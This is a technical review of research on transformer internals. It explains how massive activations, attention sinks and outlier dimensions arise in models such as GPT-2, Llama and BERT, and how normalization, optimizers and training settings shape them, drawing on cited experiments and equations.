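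In other model families, massive activations appear under different conditions. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models have them only if the text starts with a BOS token. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, they also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

### Models that survive removal

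Owen and colleagues also repeated the zero and average interventions on a wide range of models. The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text, with BOS included.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
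| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The values are close to constant in all these models, but only some models depend on them. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models do, but they noticed that zeroing the values tends to harm a model most when the values appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly, as in LLaMA-2-7B.

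Part of this pattern may come from the method, which zeroes the values once, at the layer where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B the values grow in several steps through the middle layers, so later blocks may restore much of what the intervention removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the values in Gemma-3-4B also keep growing with depth, yet zeroing them raised its perplexity from 6.88 to 172.

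Su and colleagues used a stricter test on six hybrid models. They zeroed the four largest values of the first token at the input to every softmax layer, so that no softmax layer received a restored copy. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell by between 22% and 64% of its original level, depending on the model. The loss was 5% on questions about everyday physics and 88% on the hardest test of retrieving a fact from a long text. In two of the models, they also held the RMSNorm divisor at its original value to stop the zeroing from enlarging the other channels. The losses remained substantial, so the damage comes at least partly from losing the values themselves.

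### Missing constants and gradient flow

Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that training produces massive activations because attention benefits from constant terms, which the architecture does not supply. They suggested that training builds these terms at tokens with little content, where overwriting loses little information. To test this, they retrained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head to serve as the constant, and the resulting model had no massive activations.

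Owen and colleagues confirmed the effect in GPT-2 but not in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. In the Llama-style model, the largest activation was 1,416 without the extra key and value and 1,512 with them. Attention concentrated on the extra key in layers 3 to 6, then returned to the BOS token. The lack of explicit constants is therefore not enough to explain massive activations in this type of model.

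The bias account also doesn't explain why the values are so large. Suppose the ordinary channels of a 4,096-channel vector have a root mean square of 0.5. If the massive channels together have a length of 300, they account for 98.9% of the vector's squared length. Raising that length to 3,000 increases the share to 99.99%, which hardly changes what the next block receives after normalization.

Size matters more in backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the loss. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations regulate this backward flow. If $y_t$ is a head's weighted sum of values at position $t$, then the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to the value vector of token $s$ is

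$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\, \nabla_{y_t}\mathcal L .$$

A token that receives attention from every later position also receives gradients from all of them. In models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the gradient at the first token's normalized input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. In the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by roughly the root mean square of its input, so a very large activation shrinks the gradient before it reaches earlier layers.

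To test this, the researchers reduced the gradient another way, by multiplying each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + C)$, where $C$ is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so this mainly weakens the gradient that flows back to them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's excess gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 6 times. Massive activations became much smaller, while attention sinks remained. A version that changed only the backward pass had a similar effect.

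Because only the backward pass differed, this experiment shows that gradient flow helps cause massive activations, but not that they form to regulate that flow. The change also reduces the first token's influence on the weights that write the massive values, so the values might stay small just because training pushes them up less.

One result from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also fits poorly with the regulator account. When the researchers computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 13%, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. If massive activations respond to gradients that sinks collect, fewer sinks should mean smaller activations. However, the researchers counted sinks in 64-token texts, and this model may form more sinks in longer texts.

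### Weak reading and weight decay

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ask why dozens of later blocks leave the massive activations in place when any one of these blocks could subtract them. They argue that the blocks write to the massive channels normally but respond weakly to the values there. For each weight matrix, they divide the squared weights attached to one input channel by the average over all channels. If the ratio is $r$, the channel's "read-blindness" is $1/(1+r)$, so an average channel scores 0.5 and an ignored one scores 1.

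In a 1.28-billion-parameter model, the massive channels scored 0.75 for the value matrices and 0.63 for the feed-forward inputs. They scored about 0.5 for the output matrices, which means that writing is unimpaired.

"Blindness" is too strong a word for these scores. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a third of the average squared weight. If a token's normalized vector lay entirely in such a channel, its value vector would still be about 58% of the usual length. Each score is the highest that any layer reaches, so most layers respond more strongly.

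In the same study, weak reading by the feed-forward blocks distinguished the future massive channels after 2,300 training steps, while high amplifier gain did so only after 4,500. The researchers acknowledge that this order does not establish a cause.

Their interventions suggest that massive activations do not depend on any single set of matrices responding weakly to them. When they forced the value matrices to respond equally to all directions, the largest activation fell only from 2,270 to 2,120. Doing the same to the feed-forward input matrices reduced it to 681, but those matrices were also frozen at random values, which may account for part of the drop. In both cases, the other matrices still responded weakly to the massive channels. These weak responses may help massive activations persist, but they do not explain why the activations grow.

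McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, study growth directly. In their account, AdamW, the standard optimizer, drives the growth and weight decay limits it, although the paper's subtitle refers to "weight-decay-driven growth". AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size, so small but persistent gradients can produce substantial updates. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that sustain the large channels were about a hundredth of what was needed to offset weight decay, but after AdamW's division they exceeded that amount.

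The measurements fit a simple balance. Let $m$ be the size of the massive activation and $\delta$ the strength of weight decay. If the push weakens in proportion to $1/m$ while decay pulls back in proportion to $m$, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \propto \frac{c}{m} - \delta m, \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\delta},$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the push. Quadrupling the decay should halve the peak. In a model with 51 million parameters, the peak scaled as $\delta^{-0.51}$, very close to the predicted power of −0.5. The researchers chose the $1/m$ form to match this result, so the agreement alone is weak support. But the same form also predicts growth in proportion to $\sqrt t$ before decay takes hold, and the weights that write to the massive channel did grow that way. With no decay, the activation reached no peak during the run.

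Larger models show the same tendency. In the seven-billion-parameter models of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 34%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated that one more AdamW step on their trained model would have enlarged the massive activations at every layer, mostly because of the optimizer's stored gradient history. Weight decay worked against this growth.

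The balance does not explain why the values later decline. In the 51-million-parameter model, the activation shrank while the weights that write it were still growing. The balance also doesn't determine which channels become massive. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest channels were different in every run. In the run they followed closely, the final top three already led by step 4,000 of 143,000. A second training run of LLaMA2-7B would probably produce massive activations in channels other than 1415 and 2533.

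## How a sink is wired in GPT-2 and in Llama-style models

In Llama-style models, massive activations lead to attention sinks through normalization.

### From a massive activation to a constant key

Take a vector with 4,096 channels, two of which hold 1,000 and 800, while the rest have a magnitude of 1. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000^2 + 800^2 + 4{,}094}{4{,}096}} \approx 20 .$$

With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns the large values into about 50 and 40 and shrinks the others to 0.05. The information that distinguished this token from others was in those 4,094 small channels, which hold only 0.25% of the vector's squared length. A second token with the same two large values and unrelated small ones would have a cosine similarity of 0.9975 with this one. Normalization also gives both vectors the same length, so the next block receives almost the same input from either token.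 *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun et al.) reports this effect in Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations differ from each other before the amplifying block but have cosine similarities approaching 1 after it.

A head multiplies the normalized vector by its key matrix $W_K$. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of $W_K$ for the two large channels, the sink's key is

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 50\,w_a + 40\,w_b .$$

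If the rows have similar lengths and unrelated directions, the other channels together add a vector only about 5% as long. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of such tokens usually occupy one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. The key is nearly the same in every text, so it acts almost like a stored parameter of the head. The value vector comes from the same input and is also nearly constant, so training can make it short for every text.

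Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which could turn a fixed key away from distant queries. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) cites earlier work showing that BOS sinks rely on the dimensions that rotate slowly.

### Why ordinary queries match that key

A constant key attracts attention only if queries score highly against it. The score depends on two lengths and an angle:

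$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta .$$

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than average, even though its residual vector is very large. *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for models including Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-9B. The first token's high attention score must therefore come from the angle between its key and the query. For example, a key half as long as the other keys, at a cosine of 0.6 to the query, scores higher than a full-length key at a cosine of 0.2.

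The angle between the sink's keys and other tokens' queries differs between heads. Sun and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of one typical sink head and one ordinary head. In the sink head, the sink's keys lie closer to the other tokens' queries than those tokens' own keys do. In the ordinary head, both sets of keys are about equally far from the queries. The plots use t-SNE, a projection that can distort large distances, so Gu and colleagues' direct measurements of cosine similarity are better evidence.

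*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a polarization, in which queries cluster near the first token's key and training pushes the other keys away from it. The paper argues that this leaves a head less able to tell the other tokens apart. The polarization disappears in models with a built-in sink or gate.

*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves exactly when a head can form a sink. Let $z_0$ be the sink's input vector, $z_i$ the vectors of the other tokens, and $W$ the head's query and key matrices combined. Some $W$ makes every token $j$ in a chosen group prefer the sink to all the alternatives if and only if there are vectors $a$ and $b$ with

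$$a\cdot(z_0 - z_i) > 0 \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad b\cdot z_j > 0 \;\text{ for all } j \text{ in the group}.$$

If $b\cdot z_j$ and $a\cdot(z_0-z_i)$ are both positive, $W = b\,a^\top$ works, because the sink's lead over token $i$ is their product. The sink must therefore have a larger component along $a$ than the other tokens do, and the tokens attending to it must all have a positive component along $b$. A massive activation makes the sink stand out. The other tokens tend to resemble each other, and in GPT-2 small, Dial found cosine similarities above 0.5 between the residual vectors of different positions. The paper containing the proof also reports that the cosine between BOS and other tokens never rose above zero in the inner layers. Wherever it is strictly negative, $a = z_0$ and $b = -z_0$ satisfy both conditions.

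The matrix $b\,a^\top$ uses only one dimension of the head, so even a very narrow head could form a sink. In practice, narrow heads rarely do. In Sun and colleagues' models, the share of sink heads rose steeply as head width increased from 8 to 128 dimensions. Wider heads also gave these models more attention parameters, but the share still rose when the researchers fixed the total width at 4,096, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. Narrow heads probably form sinks less often because they need their few dimensions for matching content.

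### How a Llama model recognizes the first position

Llama's rotations affect only queries and keys, so nothing in a token's starting vector marks it as the first. The BOS token could serve as the marker, but Llama models hardly need it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed BOS from Llama-3.1-8B's input and measured the share of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention. The share fell from 93.7% to 89.4% overall, but stayed at 95.4% from the third layer onwards.

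Peng and colleagues trace the sink to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, which makes its attention output longer and more consistent. At later positions, the head averages several value vectors, which partly cancel out. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the output of the first attention block had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the position 64 tokens later. The feed-forward blocks of the first two layers then amplify the difference. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, tested the idea by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink.

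Mistral-7B has a similar design but behaves differently. Without BOS, its share of first-position sinks fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, and its loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a training method that limits how far back each token can attend, which often puts the first token out of reach. They did not test this explanation by training models with and without the limit. They also counted sinks only at the first position, so Mistral may have formed sinks elsewhere.

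### The query-bias circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has two kinds of parameter that Llama models lack. It adds a learned positional embedding $p_i$ to the vector of whichever token is at position $i$, and learned biases to every query and key. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the sink in the 124-million-parameter model depends on both.

If $x_i$ is the input vector at position $i$, written as a row, the query is $x_iW_Q + b_Q$ and the key is $x_jW_K + b_K$. Their product has four terms:

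$$q_i\cdot k_j = (x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K) + (x_iW_Q)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K) + b_Q\cdot b_K .$$

The two terms that contain $b_K$ are the same for every target $j$, so softmax cancels them out. The attention weights then depend only on how well the two tokens' contents match and on the query-bias term, $\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)$. This term depends only on the target, so it raises or lowers the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query. In layers 4 to 11, $\Delta_1$ is far larger than $\Delta_j$ for any other position.

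The first feed-forward block is responsible for much of this. It transforms the first positional embedding, and the researchers define the result as

$$\mathrm{EPE}_1 = p_1 + \mathrm{FFN}_1(p_1),$$

the effective positional encoding. Three of its channels (138, 378 and 447) are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most later layers, the key matrix links the query bias most strongly to these same channels. As a result, the key made from $\mathrm{EPE}_1$ points in nearly the same direction as $b_Q$, while the keys made from other positions' encodings tend to point away from it.

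The formula omits first-layer attention and normalization. With both included, the position's actual contribution has a median cosine similarity of 0.76 with $\mathrm{EPE}_1$, so the approximation is good but not exact. Dial found that channel 447, which reaches about 3,000, gets most of its size from a slightly later feed-forward block. The two findings are compatible if the first block sets the direction and the later one amplifies it.

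Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 examples of 40 tokens each, split equally among film reviews, mathematics problems and code. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention from tokens in the second half to the first position.

| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zero all query biases | 0.251 |
| Replace the first positional embedding with the second | 0.017 |
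| Swap the EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw positional directions instead | 0.557 |
| Zero the BOS token's embedding | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Remove all positional embeddings | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

If these tokens spread their attention evenly, the first position would get about 0.034 of it. By that baseline, replacing the first position's positional embedding eliminates the sink completely. Zeroing the BOS embedding has no effect, so GPT-2's sink depends on the position and not on the token there.

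The query bias explains only part of the sink, since the first position still receives about seven times an even share of attention after the bias is removed. The rest may come from the content term, because queries at different positions share a large component that acts like an additional bias. The swap of raw positional directions is a weaker control than it seems because it exchanges only the part of the first feed-forward block's output that lies along the raw embeddings. If that part is small, the swap changes very little.

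### Sinks without massive activations

In both GPT-2 and Llama models, the sink's key comes from massive activations. Dial confirmed the link in GPT-2 small by slightly raising channel 447 of the first token after normalization. On a short prompt, this increased attention to that token for 99.9% of heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. But a model trained differently can have sinks without massive activations. The table shows the results of Sun and colleagues' normalization experiments in seven-billion-parameter models.

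| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Sandwich normalization also rescales each block's output before adding it to the stream, which makes it hard for one block to write a huge value. This row is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. If the other 4,095 channels stay near 1, a single value of 520 still holds 98.5% of the vector's squared length, so the normalized vector is nearly constant. The method does not always prevent massive activations. Gemma 2 2B normalizes before and after each block, yet Dial found that one of its channels grows to thousands over many layers. A learned gain multiplies that channel by about six at each layer.

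DynamicTanh is a cleaner test because it replaces normalization with an S-shaped function applied to each channel separately, so a large value in one channel cannot shrink the others. A massive activation therefore cannot produce a constant key this way, yet this model had the most sinks. Its heads still used the first token, but Sun and colleagues did not identify how.

Sinks can also precede massive activations within a single run of a trained model. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found the first layer at which at least half of the heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. In Qwen3, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40. The extreme activation appeared abruptly at layer 6 in both groups, so something else must have produced the sinks at layer 3.

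Dial's training experiment shows that the relative size of entries in the residual stream can matter more than their absolute size. In a GPT-2-style model, a separate learned vector for each layer replaced the BOS token's residual stream after the feed-forward block. The sink remained even though the stream's values at BOS stayed between −3 and 3. The learned vectors were sparse, with a few entries much larger than the rest, so normalization could still turn them into a near-constant input.

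If a sink does not need massive activations, they may matter more for what the sink token passes on than for forming the sink. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. In its experiments, removing the sink token's value vector restored sinks even with massive activations completely suppressed. This fits the no-op account, in which a sink is useful only if its value vector does no harm.

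### Signals with little effect on the vocabulary

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that Llama 2 models put the sink's signal in directions that barely affect their predictions. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into logits, splits the stream into perpendicular directions and shows how strongly each affects the logits. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% "dark". LLaMA2 13B has 5,120 channels, so 256 of its directions are dark. The very large vector that an early feed-forward block adds to the BOS token's stream lies almost entirely in these directions. The logit lens, a common interpretability tool that converts intermediate vectors into vocabulary scores, would tend to miss this vector.

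When Cancedda removed the dark signals from the residual stream on 405 short English texts, the loss rose sharply. Removing them from BOS alone also raised the loss. Swapping them between texts, which changed every position except BOS, caused no such jump, so the model depends on the dark signals mainly at BOS.

Other directions matter less. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark ones, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. When the filters removed dark signals, the model often generated repetitive text. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, as expected under the no-op account.

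Several other tokens in LLaMA2 13B also attract attention from many positions, and from about layer 13 their vectors have a large dark component. But their cosine similarity with BOS is close to zero, so their dark components point in different directions from BOS's. Cancedda leaves open whether these tokens are sinks. If they are, they must have different keys from BOS, unlike the nearly identical tokens that Sun and colleagues observed in Llama 2 7B.

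### What several circuits imply for general claims

Each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from some other model that still forms sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to earlier work that found sinks in models without query biases, without feed-forward blocks and without positional embeddings. They suggest that sinks reflect "a structural computational necessity" that training meets with whatever components are available. The evidence for training using whatever is available is stronger than the evidence that sinks are necessary. Models with sigmoid attention or suitable gates predict text about as well with very few sinks, so sinks are necessary at most in models with ordinary softmax attention.

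A finding about what sinks do may apply across models even when a finding about which weights produce them does not. Zeroing the query biases removes more than half of GPT-2's sink, but Llama 3 has no query biases. Removing BOS barely affects the sink in Llama models but nearly eliminates it in Mistral-7B. The same kind of edit can also have opposite effects in different models. Yang and Song changed how the variation among token vectors was distributed across directions, using a pattern learned from each model's states shortly before a sink forms. This slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. An intervention on sinks therefore needs testing in each architecture, even when the attention maps look the same.

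## Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions are large at many tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few. In LLaMA2 the two occur in separate channels, but in other models they can share one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that channels 1806 and 1423 of Qwen3-235B exceed 1,000 at the first token, and that channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens. Models without strong attention sinks are better evidence that the two are distinct. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has a learned sink built into its attention and no massive activations, yet it still has outlier dimensions. In Qwen3-Next, which can scale down its attention output directly, no value exceeds 38.5, but channel 1572 is consistently larger than the rest.

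### Early ablations

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, with a learned gain and bias for each channel. They looked for channels where both parameters were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base has two such channels out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. Zeroing their gains and biases throughout the network changed only 48 parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of channels gave an average loss of 2.31.

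Models also depended on both channels after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Zeroing the channels in fine-tuned models lowered scores on a set of language tests by 8.6 to 44.1 points. But when the researchers zeroed them before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points, so the models could learn the tasks almost as well without them.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) came across outlier dimensions while working on quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. A simple eight-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest magnitude into 127 steps. If the largest magnitude is 60, each step is about 0.47, and every value with a magnitude below about 0.24 rounds to zero. One outlier dimension can therefore erase much of the information in the others.

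"LLM.int8()" (Dettmers et al., 2022) kept the outlier channels in 16 bits and quantized the rest. It set the cutoff for an outlier's magnitude at 6 because handling larger values separately removed nearly all the damage from quantization. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, each sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, all in six channels. Zeroing those channels raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing six random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

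Both studies compare outlier channels with random channels, which hold much smaller values. Zeroing an outlier channel removes more of the vector and also changes the scale factor at the next normalization. Replacing the channel with its average would be more informative than zeroing it.

### Why single channels grow large

Kovaleva and colleagues attributed BERT's outliers to the gains and biases of LayerNorm. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models of 130 million parameters with several kinds of normalization. Outliers appeared in all of the models and were most extreme with a version of normalization that has no learned parameters, so learned gains are not necessary for outliers to form.

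Without learned gains, the architecture treats all channels of the residual stream alike. If every vector in the stream were rotated and the weight matrices adjusted to match, the model would compute the same function, because RMSNorm scales each vector based only on its length. But a value that had been in one channel would now be spread over many. When large values nevertheless line up with individual channels, researchers say the stream has a privileged basis. Something in training must have caused this alignment.

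The main suspect is Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. It changes each weight $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, and $v_i$ is a running average of its square. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.01). On the first step, Adam divides each entry by roughly its own size, so both weights move equally far, in a direction about 45° from the gradient. If the axes were rotated so that the gradient lay along one of them, the step would follow the gradient exactly. Adam's updates therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, while those of ordinary gradient descent do not.

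Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this explanation in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. As He and colleagues report, outliers shrank when the optimizer worked in randomly rotated coordinates. He and colleagues obtained a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs AdamW in rotated coordinates that it adapts during training. They measured outliers by the kurtosis of the channel sizes,

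$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\tfrac1d\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2},$$

where $s_j$ is the root mean square of channel $j$ over all tokens and $d$ is the number of channels. The result is 1 if all channels are equally large and $d$ if a single channel dominates. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing AdamW with SOAP reduced the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

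Kurtosis does not distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations, because a single value of 2,600 in a text of 2,048 tokens is enough to give its channel a root mean square of 57.

Low kurtosis also doesn't mean that the tokens have no large component in common. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations, with $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ channels as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. He and colleagues show that

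$$n^2 d\cdot\mathrm{Kurt} + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right side is large when the tokens' vectors are alike. It equals $n^2d^2$ when they are all identical, whether the shared vector lies in one channel (kurtosis $d$) or is spread evenly over all of them (kurtosis 1). In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layer with the worst outliers, where kurtosis passed 1,000, also had the most similar token vectors. Changing the optimizer could spread a shared component over many channels without removing it.

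Training settings affect outliers too. Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers spread to every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters, which suggested that outliers arise as models grow. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian, Dash et al., 2023) compared six-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training settings. Eight-bit quantization reduced performance by 0.09% at a weight decay of 0.1 and by 1.36% at 0.001. Limiting the size of gradients also helped. Dropout, which randomly drops activations during training, made the damage worse, as did training in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than bf16. A 52-billion-parameter model trained with the best settings lost only about a quarter of a percent. These figures are indirect evidence about outliers, since they measure the damage from quantization, but they show that scale alone does not make a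 model hard to quantize.

Normalization contributes to outliers even without learned gains. He et al. built a transformer block that normalizes only queries and keys and scales down what it adds to the residual stream. At seven billion parameters, kurtosis peaked below 10 with this block but averaged over 600 across layers with the standard design, at similar loss. Conversely, *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports larger outliers in a version of LLaMA-3.2-1B that normalizes twice. He et al. attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalization and an optimizer that scales each coordinate separately.

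### A large training run without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) addressed both causes when training a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters on one trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with Muon for all weights except the token embeddings. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole and makes its singular values roughly equal, so it doesn't favour particular coordinates. They also gave RMSNorm a single gain for all channels instead of one per channel, and added learned matrices after the embeddings and before the final prediction to spread out any outliers that arose there.

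In trial runs of 100 billion tokens, the excess kurtosis of the activations (which is zero for a normal distribution) was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with all three changes. Muon alone reduced it only to 1,575. Muon combined with one of the other two changes gave 67 or 703, depending on which one was added. The optimizer is therefore only part of the explanation, at least in this design.

The trillion-token model also stayed free of outliers. Before quantization, it averaged 44.4 on ten benchmarks, against 45.9 for a model trained with Adam on the same data, and it scored lower on nine of the ten. Its training was about 2% slower. After four-bit quantization, it scored higher than the Adam model, averaging 35.7 against 26.5. Its small deficit before quantization may not come from the lack of outliers, because the two runs also differed in optimizer, learning rate and architecture.

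Attention sinks remained in the outlier-free model, which is further evidence that sinks do not need extreme activations.

### Outliers as a control on scale

Qiu and colleagues propose a housekeeping role for outlier dimensions, which they call "residual sinks". In their account, a large channel shrinks all the others through RMSNorm but adds little to the output because its gain is tiny. In one of their models, channel 304 was the outlier at nearly every token. Its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1.

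Let $r$ be the outlier's share of the vector's length, $|h_k|/\lVert h\rVert$, and let its gain be at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain, $g_{\max}$. The root mean square of the normalized output then satisfies

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output}) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the limit is $0.44\,g_{\max}$ at $r = 0.9$ and $0.14\,g_{\max}$ at $r = 0.99$. If the other gains are roughly equal, the output is close to this limit, so the network can weaken a block's input just by enlarging one channel.

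Even a constant outlier preserves differences in length between tokens that RMSNorm would otherwise erase. The gains cannot reproduce this effect because they apply the same scaling to every token. Suppose that two tokens' ordinary channels have lengths of 1 and 2. Without an outlier, RMSNorm gives both the same length. If each vector also has a value of 10 in one extra channel, the ordinary parts come out at about 10% and 20% of that length. An outlier that varies between tokens could adjust the scale of each one separately.

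To test the account, Qiu and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The standard model had a loss of 1.964 and a peak activation of 6,000. Capping activations at 1,000 raised the loss to 1.970, and capping them at 100 made training diverge. These caps also restrict massive activations, so they repeated the test with gated attention, which lets each head scale down its own output and reduces both sinks and massive activations. The loss was then 1.957 without a cap and 1.960 with a cap of 10. Outlier dimensions therefore seem to matter much less than massive activations, and the 0.003 difference in loss could be partly due to chance.

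They also replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which prevents outliers from rescaling anything. The peak activation fell to 73, but training converged only at a low learning rate and the loss rose to 2.216. In other experiments, performance barely changed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports almost equal perplexity with DynamicTanh and RMSNorm, and He and colleagues' block matched the standard design in models of up to seven billion parameters. An extra loss term described in *TWEO* reduced outliers from over 10,000 to under 20, with performance comparable to the baseline. Transformers may therefore need some control over scale, but outliers don't have to provide it.

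The best evidence for the rescaling account comes from an experiment in which the weights could take over the outliers' role. Qiu and colleagues added a learned factor for each channel before RMSNorm, so that a channel could be moderate in the residual stream but large when the divisor was computed. With gated attention, this reduced the peak activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In a larger model, one channel had a factor of 7.19 before normalization and a gain of 0.06 after it, so it was enlarged for the division and then suppressed, as the account predicts.

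### Solving a task with one channel

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, present evidence that some outlier dimensions carry information about the answer to a particular task. A part that only controls scale would be expected to carry little such information. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. For each model and task, they took the channel that varied most across sentence representations and chose a cutoff using the training data. They classified new sentences by whether that one channel was above or below the cutoff.

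| Model | Full model, average accuracy | One channel, average accuracy | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% |

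The averages hide large differences between tasks. GPT-2 scored 91.8% on film reviews with the full model and 91.7% with the single channel. Pythia-410M lost no accuracy at deciding whether a sentence answers a question, but fell from 71.9% to 47.7% at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

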